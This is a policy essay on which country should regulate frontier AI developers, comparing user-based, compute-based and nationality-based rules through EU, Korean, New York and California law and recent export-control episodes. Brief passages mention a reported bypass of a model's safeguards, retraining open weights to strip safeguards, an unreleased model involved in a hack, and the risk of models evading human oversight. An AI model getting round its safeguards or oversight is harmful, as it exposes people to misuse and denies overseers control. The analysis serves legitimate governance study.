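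| Is it costly to avoid? | Yes during a run; before it, only if suitable clusters elsewhere are scarce | No, because requests can go to another country |
| How many countries can claim? | Usually two, the host and the operator's home country | Potentially many, and they can change by the minute |
| Can they enforce? | Yes, until the weights leave | Only against the local servers |
| Do the people at risk have a say? | Only those who live in the host country | Only those who live in the host country |

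Country B's power falls sharply once training ends. If the developer copies the weights to Country A and deletes them from the data centre, Country B has nothing left to seize. It could demand a deposit before the run and keep the money if the developer later broke the rules. But the developer might then choose another host, especially if the deposit were large and several countries were competing for the data centre's business.

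Country D could keep some influence for longer. If its company operates data centres in many countries, Country D can attach the same conditions to all of them. The conditions would still apply if the developer moved between those data centres, but not if it switched to an operator from another country or built its own data centre. American companies operate so much of the world's compute that the United States could make either option expensive, while most other countries could not.

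Country C has no part in this, although 1.2 million of its residents use the model every day. Country B has no duty to consult Country C, and a rule based on where the model was trained would not entitle Country C to know that the training run took place.

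## Can the location of the users decide who regulates?

Under a user-based nexus rule, a country may regulate a model because people there use it. In the running case, Country C would therefore have a claim to regulate, which it lacks under a compute rule. A developer can move its servers and its next training run, but it can leave a market only by giving up the customers there. Several governments already apply this kind of rule to foreign developers, but their laws differ in what counts as a connection. These differences matter most for models without ordinary users.

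### Placing a model on the European market

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act sets out whom the Act covers. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* and gives the current wording in *Article 2 Scope*.

Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is in the EU. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, for payment or free. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as "the first making available" of it on the EU market.

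A developer with no office or server in Europe therefore comes under the Act when it opens its service to Europeans. The Commission's 2018 tax proposal set a threshold of 100,000 users, but the AI Act has no minimum. It spares smaller developers by reserving its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

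A second, broader rule in Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers based outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies to foreign companies, but only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. To decide whether a company is making such an offer, regulators look for signs that it wanted European customers, such as prices in euros. A website that Europeans can open is not enough by itself. The OECD looked for similar signs when it outlined significant economic presence (SEP).

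The output rule has no such requirement. Suppose a recruitment firm outside the EU uses an AI system to rank job applicants and sends the ranking to an employer in Paris. The rule's wording covers the company that made the system, even if it never sought European customers or heard of the employer, because the employer uses the output in the EU. The rule is meant to stop European companies from avoiding the Act by having the work done abroad. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions only output intended for use in the EU, which would exempt a maker who could not have foreseen that use. Courts use such passages to interpret the articles but cannot override the text with them, so it is unclear how much protection this gives.

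The output rule is less useful for frontier safety than its breadth suggests, because it refers only to AI systems. A model is the trained set of weights, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot with its interface. The Act requires companies that place the most capable models on the market to evaluate them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. If only a system's output reaches Europe, the developer may have to follow the rules for systems but not those for models. The rules for systems mostly concern particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and would do little about a model that can plan a cyberattack.

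### South Korea's thresholds

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 4(1) covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. The Forum thinks this could include a foreign company whose AI-driven analysis affects the Korean market only indirectly, which might make the law broader than the EU's. Article 4(1) is also looser than the effects principle in the US Restatement, which requires a substantial effect. The responsible ministry is postponing most investigations during 2026, so the limits of Article 4(1) are still untested.

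The Act also has numerical thresholds for foreign companies with no address or office in Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
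- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

These thresholds resemble those for SEP, particularly the Commission's, which also required a firm to meet only one of three. But only the third Korean threshold counts anything in Korea, so a large company could meet the first with a handful of Korean customers. Unlike SEP thresholds, which determine whether a tax applies, the Korean thresholds do not determine whether the Act applies. A foreign company below all three must still obey the Act, but it need not have anyone in Korea for the ministry to contact.

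Some critics say the thresholds cover too few companies, and others say they cover too many. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that they exempt all but the largest global technology companies. That is a fair description of the first and third thresholds, but the second is $6.6 million a year in revenue from AI, which many fairly small companies earn.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised the same figures in a draft of the rules as arbitrary. It argued that a system's risk should trigger oversight, regardless of the company's location or size. The objection about location misses the purpose of the duty, because Korean companies already have an address in Korea and only foreign ones need a representative there. But ITIF is right that revenue and user numbers are poor measures of danger.

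Under the Korean rules, the heaviest safety duties depend on whether training used more than 10^26 operations, whether the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and whether it could broadly affect fundamental rights, not on company size. ITIF also objects to the compute threshold, because a developer can make a model far more capable through small adjustments that use little compute. It would have Korea's AI safety institute test models after release. Such tests would find problems that appear only in everyday use, but they would come too late to prevent a disaster in a model's first week.

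### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 have nearly the same definitions and duties but differ in territorial scope. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of these connections is enough. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so serving customers in New York counts. The Act does not define "developed" or "operating", but their ordinary meanings would include training in New York and running the model on servers there.

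Even a small connection to New York brings the whole model under the state's rules. A developer that sells a model to New Yorkers must describe how it protects the model's weights, wherever they are stored. It must also report serious incidents involving the model, and the reporting section does not limit this duty to incidents in New York.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has no territorial clause. Read literally, it covers a laboratory in Seoul that trains a large enough model, even if the laboratory has no staff or customers in California. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because American courts generally presume that a state legislature means to regulate events within its own state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help protect its law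 from constitutional challenges.

California may not have needed such a clause. Several leading developers have their head offices there, so the state can regulate them as local companies without relying on where their users are.

### The four laws in Country C

Suppose Country C copies each of these laws, replacing the original jurisdiction's name with its own. The developer in the running case sells its model to Country C's residents from abroad, which satisfies all four. Its 3×10^26 training operations are thirty times the EU's threshold and three times the others. It meets all three Korean thresholds, with $900 million in revenue, all or most of it from AI, and 1.2 million daily users.

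| Law that Country C copies | Does it apply to a model on sale there? | Does it apply to a model that the developer uses only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the first customer | Probably not, with some exceptions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, and the developer needs a local representative | Doubtful without an effect on the local market or users |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, because the developer deploys it partly in Country C | No, unless staff or computers there develop or run it |
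| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes on the wording, but a court might require a local connection |

A smaller developer would have lighter duties in New York and California, even with an identical model. If this one had a tenth of the revenue and users, it would earn $90 million and have 120,000 daily users in Country C. It would still meet the Korean threshold for AI revenue, and its duties in the EU would not change. But it would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" in New York and California. In those states, it would have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but not write a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. ITIF's objection to the Korean thresholds therefore applies more strongly to the American ones.

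### Models with no users

A rule based on users' location does not cover a model that its developer does not release, because the model has no users in any market. This could soon be true of the most dangerous models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

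The sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies are consistent with their account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. So an internal model can harm outsiders who never agreed to use it.

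Developers usually use a model internally before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A law that applied only from the day of release would not have covered those six months. Developers now use their models to help design the next ones, so an unsafe model could affect its successors before any regulator knows about it.

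Pistillo writes that whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question". The duties for frontier models begin when a developer places a model on the market, and it is unclear whether a developer that uses its model only internally has done so. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties should not apply if a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could apply if the model is essential to something the developer sells, as might be the case if an unreleased model runs the safety filters on the developer's European chatbot.

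A second argument relies on the Act's rules for AI systems. A company can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union", so the Act could apply if staff in a European office used the internal system. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU. But the developer could avoid both rules by giving access only to staff outside the EU. Even if the rules applied, they would impose only the duties for systems.

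Two exceptions in the Act make it harder to argue that internal models are covered. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, and it exempts research, testing or development done before a product reaches the market. A developer could argue that an internal model is a research tool, especially if it is mainly used to help build better models. That argument is weaker if the model is also used to write contracts, answer customers' emails or screen job applicants, because it then has purposes other than research.

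A developer could also keep its model in-house and sell the model's output. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies while giving outsiders some access through products for business, science and mathematics. If a European drug company bought molecules designed by a developer's internal AI system, it would be using the system's output in the EU, and the output rule could apply. Even then, the developer might not have placed the model on the market, so it might escape the duties for frontier models.

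The Korean law's reference to effects on the market might cover sales like these. It is less likely to cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research, partly because the Act's duties apply to companies that develop and provide AI systems or use them to offer products and services.

New York and California directly require large developers to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Both states also require regular summaries of these risks, which they keep confidential. The public learns less, because the detailed report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys it to others.

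New York's duty applies to each model separately. If a developer sells an older model in New York but builds and uses its newest one entirely in other states, the scope clause excludes the newest one. This may seldom happen, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in New York City, and a model that employees there can use is probably "operating" partly in the state. California's law avoids the problem because its duties apply to all the developer's frontier models, wherever they are.

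Country C has no such offices, so New York's wording would give it no information about the developer's internal models. It could instead combine the two laws, so that any developer that sold one model to its residents would have to report on all its frontier models, including those it never released. Country C would have to show a genuine connection with the internal model, which would be difficult if the model had nothing to do with the product on sale, but easier if the developer used it to build or run that product. The law would still not apply to a developer with no customers in the country.

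### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. People in almost every country can then use the model on the same day, and the developer cannot withdraw it because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

Existing laws apply to publishing model weights. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines "deploy" to include making a model available for "copying", so a developer must publish its report on a frontier model by the time it publishes the weights. New York uses the same definition. In the EU, a free download can count as placing a model on the market. The open-source exemption in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act mentions only AI systems, not models, and the Act's other relief for open models excludes those with systemic risk.

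The difficulty comes after publication. If Country C finds that the model helps people attack hospitals, it can order the developer to correct the fault, but the developer can correct only the next version. The developer also cannot cut off a dangerous user or report incidents it never hears about. It does not know how many people in Country C run the model, so the Korean threshold for daily users would be nearly impossible to apply.

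South Korea faced this problem with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February 2025 the country's data protection authority announced that it was temporarily suspending new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy concerns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so Koreans could still download those and run them on their own computers. The suspension made some sense for privacy, since a model on a local computer need not send data to China, but it would have done little against a model that was dangerous in itself.

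Other people can also change a published model. ITIF's point about small adjustments applies here, because someone with a few chips can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. New York and California would probably not treat that person as a frontier developer, because their definition refers to the compute a person has used, or intends to use, to train the model, and the retraining would use far less than 10^26 operations. The original developer may have complied with every duty.

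A developer can try to exclude a country through its licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, does not permit individuals who live in the EU or companies based there to use them. This may help Meta argue that it did not place the models on the European market, but it does not prevent anyone in Europe from copying the files, and it is unlikely to deter a criminal who wants to misuse the models.

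For published weights, only the duties that apply before publication therefore matter. Country C could require an evaluation first, but nearly two hundred other countries would have an equally good claim to require one. If one of them persuaded the developer not to publish, nobody in the others would get the model either.

### Blocking a country's users

A developer that sells access to a model can choose which countries to serve. It can check internet addresses and ask for a local telephone number or payment card when people register. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from connecting their software to its models.

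A developer can avoid a country's law by blocking users there, but it then gives up its business in that country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy, and the changes were fairly cheap.

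Users can evade a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country, so the developer sees that server's address. Checks on telephone numbers and payment cards are harder to evade, but resellers abroad can open accounts and pass on access. In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its rules to exclude companies majority-owned from places where it does not operate, including Chinese-owned subsidiaries in other countries. It evidently thought that checking the customer's location was not enough.

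Suppose the developer in the running case blocks Country C, but 5% of its users there, or 60,000 people, continue to use the model every day through VPNs. They appear in the developer's records as residents of other countries, so Country C has no visible users or revenue to cite. Even if they were counted, 60,000 users is far below Korea's threshold. The developer can also argue that it no longer offers the model in Country C.

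The people who evade the block may be the ones a safety regulator worries about most. Someone who wants help with homework may switch to another chatbot, while someone planning a cyberattack has a stronger reason to get around the block. Blocking is therefore better at ending the developer's legal connection with Country C than at protecting the people who live there.

A rule based on where output is used could preserve part of that connection. If a company abroad used the developer's product to prepare reports for clients in Country C, a law like Article 2(1)(c) could still apply. Applying it to use through a VPN would be harder, because the developer could argue that it had tried to keep its output out of the country.

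A model's users can also be hard to identify. Many people use frontier models through another company's product, such as a hospital's booking system. If that system serves two million patients in Country C, the developer may have one customer there or two million users, depending on how the law defines a user. A threshold based on the developer's own customer accounts would miss the patients. New York's wording is better in this respect because it applies to a model deployed even partly in the state and sets no minimum number of users.

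### The five tests with and without users

| Test | Model that the developer sells as a service | Model that it uses only internally | Model whose weights it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind in time? | Before release in the country, but usually after training | No | Only if the duties apply before publication |
| Is it costly to avoid? | Yes in a large market, less so in a small one | No, because the developer has no customers to give up | Yes, because it would have to give up publishing |
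| How many countries can claim? | Every country with users | None, unless the law uses another connection | Almost all |
| Can they enforce? | They can threaten the developer's access to their market | Hardly | Before publication, perhaps; afterwards they cannot recover the copies |
| Do the people at risk have a say? | Those in countries with users do | No | In principle nearly everyone does, but often too late |

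A rule based on users' location is strongest when the model is sold in a large market, because a developer can move its servers but can't easily replace a market the size of the European Union. The same legal claim gives Country C much less influence.

A country can influence what developers do before they have users there by making earlier precautions a condition of sale. For example, it could refuse to admit a model unless the developer had protected the weights since training began and kept records of its tests. The condition would affect only developers that planned to sell in that country.

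If users' location decides who regulates, more than a hundred countries could claim the right to regulate a popular model, many more than under a rule based on the training site. Their orders could contradict each other, and developers could block small countries rather than spend time reading their rules.

The user rule gives Country C's residents a say that a compute rule would not, but it does not help a country where the developer has no customers. New York's office may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", which the Act does not define and which might include foreign governments. California's law allows its officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. If the developer never releases its next model, Country C may depend on what another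 government chooses to tell it.

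## Can the developer's home country decide who regulates?

Under a nexus rule based on nationality, a developer's home country, Country A in the running case, would regulate it. Country A's claim would not depend on where the developer's data centres or customers are, so it would cover a model that the developer trains abroad and never releases. But it is difficult to decide which country a company belongs to, because companies can change their nationality, as many have done to save tax.

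### Where a company belongs

In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice decided which government could bring a claim on behalf of a company that supplied electricity in Spain. Belgium argued that most shareholders were Belgian. The Court held that the right belonged to Canada, because the company was incorporated and had its registered office there.

Place of incorporation is the easiest of the usual tests to apply and the easiest to manipulate, since a company can register in many countries without employing anyone there. The United States uses it for tax. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American export rules also treat entities incorporated elsewhere as foreign. An American bank's London subsidiary therefore counts as foreign under those rules.

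A law can instead use the location of the headquarters, where the senior executives and their staff work. Some tax laws use the place of effective management, where people actually make the main business decisions. This is usually the headquarters, but a board can try to shift it by meeting in another country. The remaining option is to follow the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent, the company that no other company controls. A group cannot avoid this test by operating through a subsidiary, but it can add a new parent company in another country above the existing one.

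A company can also have no country of residence for tax purposes. In 2013 a US Senate subcommittee reported that one of Apple's subsidiaries was incorporated in Ireland but managed from California. Ireland then looked mainly at where a company was managed and the United States at where it was incorporated, so neither treated the subsidiary as resident. It received about $30 billion between 2009 and 2012 and paid no corporate income tax on it to any national government. Ireland has since changed its law. An AI developer could similarly fall outside both countries' AI laws if its country of incorporation regulated only companies headquartered there and the country of its headquarters regulated only companies incorporated there.

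Companies can also change nationality through a corporate inversion, in which an existing company becomes the subsidiary of a new foreign parent while the business stays where it was. In 2015 the medical device maker Medtronic merged with a smaller company, Covidien, under a new Irish parent, but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota.

Since 2004, US tax law has treated the new parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it, unless the group does substantial business in the new country. Medtronic's shareholders ended up with about 70% of the new parent. Pfizer planned a similar move to Ireland but dropped it in 2016, two days after the US Treasury tightened the rules. A country could write a similar rule into an AI law, so that a developer whose laboratory stayed there remained subject to the law regardless of who owned the developer.

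### Would a developer leave?

A frontier developer would find it harder to move than a holding company that only owns shares, which needs just some paperwork and a few board meetings. The developer would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate or leave them within reach of the old regulator. Its American shareholders would often owe tax on their gains when they exchanged their shares for those of a foreign parent, which is expensive if the company's value has multiplied. US law also bars most inverted companies from federal contracts, and the United States could restrict the new home country's access to American chips.

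In other ways a developer is easier to move than a manufacturer, because it can rent chips in a third country and copy its weights abroad. But the old home country may require an export licence for that copying. According to the Harvard Law Review, chatting with a model is probably not an export, but giving someone the weights probably is. Tax authorities have a milder version of this power, since many charge an exit tax on the untaxed gains of a company that leaves.

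There is little evidence on how often companies move to escape regulation. *AI regulation* argues that this "seems to be a relatively rare scenario", even for firms that deliver digital products, partly because governments can extend their laws to follow them. This is an impression that isn't based on a count of cases. The article also gives Ireland as a counterexample. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs and exports they brought gave it a reason to keep its rules light. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. However, the large American companies in Ireland mostly set up subsidiaries there and kept their head offices in the United States.

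Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* by the Chinese magazine writer 荣 (2026). In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said that the deal was over and that it was independent again.

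The Manus case shows that a small AI company can move abroad within months, but also that its former home country may still have power over it a year later. The case is weaker evidence about safety rules, because Manus did not train frontier models and 荣 describes the move as a way to sell technology developed in China to an American company rather than as an escape from regulation. No frontier developer is known to have moved its head office abroad to avoid a safety law, but these laws are new and still fairly cheap to obey, so developers' behaviour so far is a poor guide to how they would respond to strict ones.

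### One regulator for each developer

A home country can question a developer's executives, demand internal documents and send inspectors to its offices without asking another government. It can do this before training starts and even if the developer never releases the model. If only the home country regulates, the developer receives one set of orders, and its regulator can learn over several years how the company works. An American regulator would have few companies to study, because only five to ten American firms were developing frontier AI in 2025, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

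Their paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that AI safety laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This suits a nationality rule because companies, unlike models, have a nationality. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

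They chose spending partly because compute thresholds can miss models that reason for longer, as Ansari also notes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A legislature also has to decide what compute to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run, and two states with the same threshold could count that compute differently. The threshold may also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

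Many dangers also have little to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to protect a powerful algorithm, which a hostile government steals and uses to build its own models. Another developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other is weaker but can explain how to make a biological weapon. They compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

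A company-based law could require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision that might be dangerous, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The reports would also cover internal deployment, such as a developer's use of an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. By contrast, a law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

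A developer could try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that a split would be obvious in such a small industry. This is convincing within one country, but a regulator would find it harder to add up the spending of affiliates abroad, because it may not be able to demand their accounts.

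They are less confident about developers that spend less, and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. The problem could arise even at the frontier, as in the running case. If the developer makes a profit of $180 million on revenue of $900 million, its costs are $720 million. Even if all of that went on research, it would spend less than the $1 billion threshold, although its model is well above the usual compute threshold. They mention a compromise that would cover this developer, in which training one model above the compute threshold brings the whole company under the law.

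Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote with American law in mind, and their proposal does not settle which country should regulate a developer with ties to several.

### The American order of June 2026

The US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how fast a home country can act. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

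Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it look for flaws in software. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It had an interest in saying so, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the order made anyone safer.

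The order's legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a certain export. According to Just Security, it had often sent such letters to stop companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

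It is also doubtful whether using a model online is an export at all. The user receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a large number of its answers. But people can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, and the rules still do not treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model.)

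Anthropic complied that evening anyway. A company whose offices, executives and investors are mostly in one country has good reason to obey that country's government before disputing its orders. The order also faced few checks. The head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Users abroad could still use Anthropic's other models, but they lost access to both of these and were among the last to regain it. On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners", which were major American firms and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s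 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Foreign governments had no formal role in these decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff still counted as foreign nationals under the order. The suspension protected people abroad as well as Americans if the flaw was serious, but if it was trivial, foreign users lost a service for 18 days and their own governments could not overrule the decision.

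The US government soon influenced another release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default".

In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such cases but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but the events of June support its description. It is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto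 AI*). A regulator in another country therefore cannot be sure that an American developer is free to let it test a model.

### China's draft list

In October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft covers restricted models that companies install abroad, but not access to them through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

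China's commerce ministry said that its export controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China, as 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026) reports. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app or website receives only its answers, so no export takes place. Critics of the American order take a similar view. A developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but could get one automatically if it used its own cloud servers abroad.

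Under China's draft, a large model's core technology would need permission to leave the country if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. California uses the same number of operations to decide which developers have safety duties.

Technology that is already public is exempt, and developers that publish more technology would get automatic licences, according to the ministry's statement in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). 荣 gives Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as an example of a model that is above the parameter threshold and cannot use the exemption because its weights are not public. The exemption does cover the published versions of two other large models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

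The draft has changed little for users abroad so far because it is still open for comment. For now, companies only have to register before they export a listed technology. If China adopts the draft, people who use Chinese chatbots should notice no difference, but a foreign hospital that wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own computers, to keep patients' records private, would depend on a Chinese licence.

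The ministry gives safety as one reason for the list, which would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software automatically. Chinese analysts say the list also aims to prevent the "outflow of core technologies", according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The exemption for online access fits this second aim better than it fits safety, because a criminal abroad could still ask a restricted model for help through its API, and the list does not require the developer to test for that.

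### Two governments for everyone

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a pure nationality rule would leave the safety of frontier models to two governments, neither of which has to act. Maldonado counts three American states and the EU as having laws on the most capable models, while a federal definition of such models exists only in a draft bill. If only the home country's rules applied, people abroad harmed by an American developer would depend on the laws of a few states where they cannot vote.

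Like a host country, a home country gains from the industry while much of the possible harm would fall elsewhere. It also gets most of the tax and some strategic advantage, and it could even use safety powers to favour its own companies. The early return of Mythos 5 to American firms may have had a sound security reason, but it gave them several days' use of a model that their foreign competitors lacked.

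These interests partly overlap. A pandemic that began with a model's advice would kill people in the home country too, so its government has a strong reason to require safeguards against biological weapons. It has less reason to worry about a model that, when prompted in a language few of its residents speak, helps criminals attack hospitals, and almost none to stop its own spies from using a model abroad.

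A home country's power also ends when a developer publishes its weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point. China's draft makes publication easier than a private sale abroad. This would benefit foreign users, but they would also have to deal with any danger in the model themselves.

### Country A and the five tests

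Suppose the developer in the running case has its offices and staff in Country A and wants to escape a new safety law there. It creates a parent company in Country E, which has no such law, and holds its board meetings there, but its researchers stay in Country A.

| Test of nationality | Home country before | Home country after |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation of the company that trains the model | A | A |
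| Headquarters | A | A |
| Place of effective management | A | E, if the board really makes the main decisions there |
| Ultimate parent | A | E |

Country A could prevent the escape by applying its law to any developer that meets any one of the four tests. To avoid the law, the developer would then have to move its staff and its operating company as well. But if Country E later passed a similar law, both countries would claim authority over the developer, and it would lose the benefit of having a single regulator.

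| Test | Rule based on the developer's nationality |
|---|---|
| Does it bind in time? | Yes, from before training, and for models that the developer never releases |
| Is it costly to avoid? | Yes if the law follows the staff and laboratory; no if it follows only the registration or the parent |
| How many countries can claim? | Usually one, but two or more if they use different tests of nationality |
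| Can they enforce? | Yes, because the executives, records and much of the property are there |
| Do the people at risk have a say? | Only those who live in the home country |

Country A does better than Countries B and C on the first four tests, but no better than Country B on the fifth. Its government could inspect the developer's unreleased model and find that the model could disable Country C's power grid. The nationality rule would not require Country A to warn anyone, and if Country A had a secret framework like the American one, the developer might not know whether it was allowed to warn anyone itself.

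## Can a country enforce its rules on a developer that has nothing there?

Country C has a good legal claim to regulate a model that 1.2 million of its residents use every day. But the developer has no office there for officials to inspect and no bank account they can freeze. Tax authorities collect tax from many foreign sellers in the same position. Privacy regulators have had less success with AI companies, and some of the largest fines they have imposed appear to be unpaid.

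### How far may a country reach?

International law requires a genuine connection between a country and what it regulates. The factors in the 1987 American Restatement's reasonableness test included the activity's link with the country's territory, the importance of the regulation, people's justified expectations, other countries' interests and the likelihood of conflicting laws. By that standard, Country C could reasonably require tests of a model on sale to its residents, but it would have a weak case for deciding what the developer may sell in Country A.

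The current Restatement dropped this test, but courts use similar ideas to limit the reach of their own countries' laws. In *Alcoa* (1945), a US appeals court held that American antitrust law covered foreign companies' agreements that were meant to affect American imports and did. In *Empagran* (2004), a case about vitamin makers that had fixed prices worldwide, the Supreme Court held that buyers in countries such as Ecuador and Ukraine could not use American antitrust law to recover losses that were independent of the price-fixing's effects in the United States. By the same reasoning, Country C could act against harm to its own residents but not against separate harm in other countries.

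European courts ask whether the effects are immediate, substantial and foreseeable. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that probable effects could be enough. A regulator could cite this ruling to act before a model causes any damage. The regulator would have a stronger case against a model about to go on sale than against one the developer keeps to itself, because Intel's conduct was part of a strategy that covered the European market.

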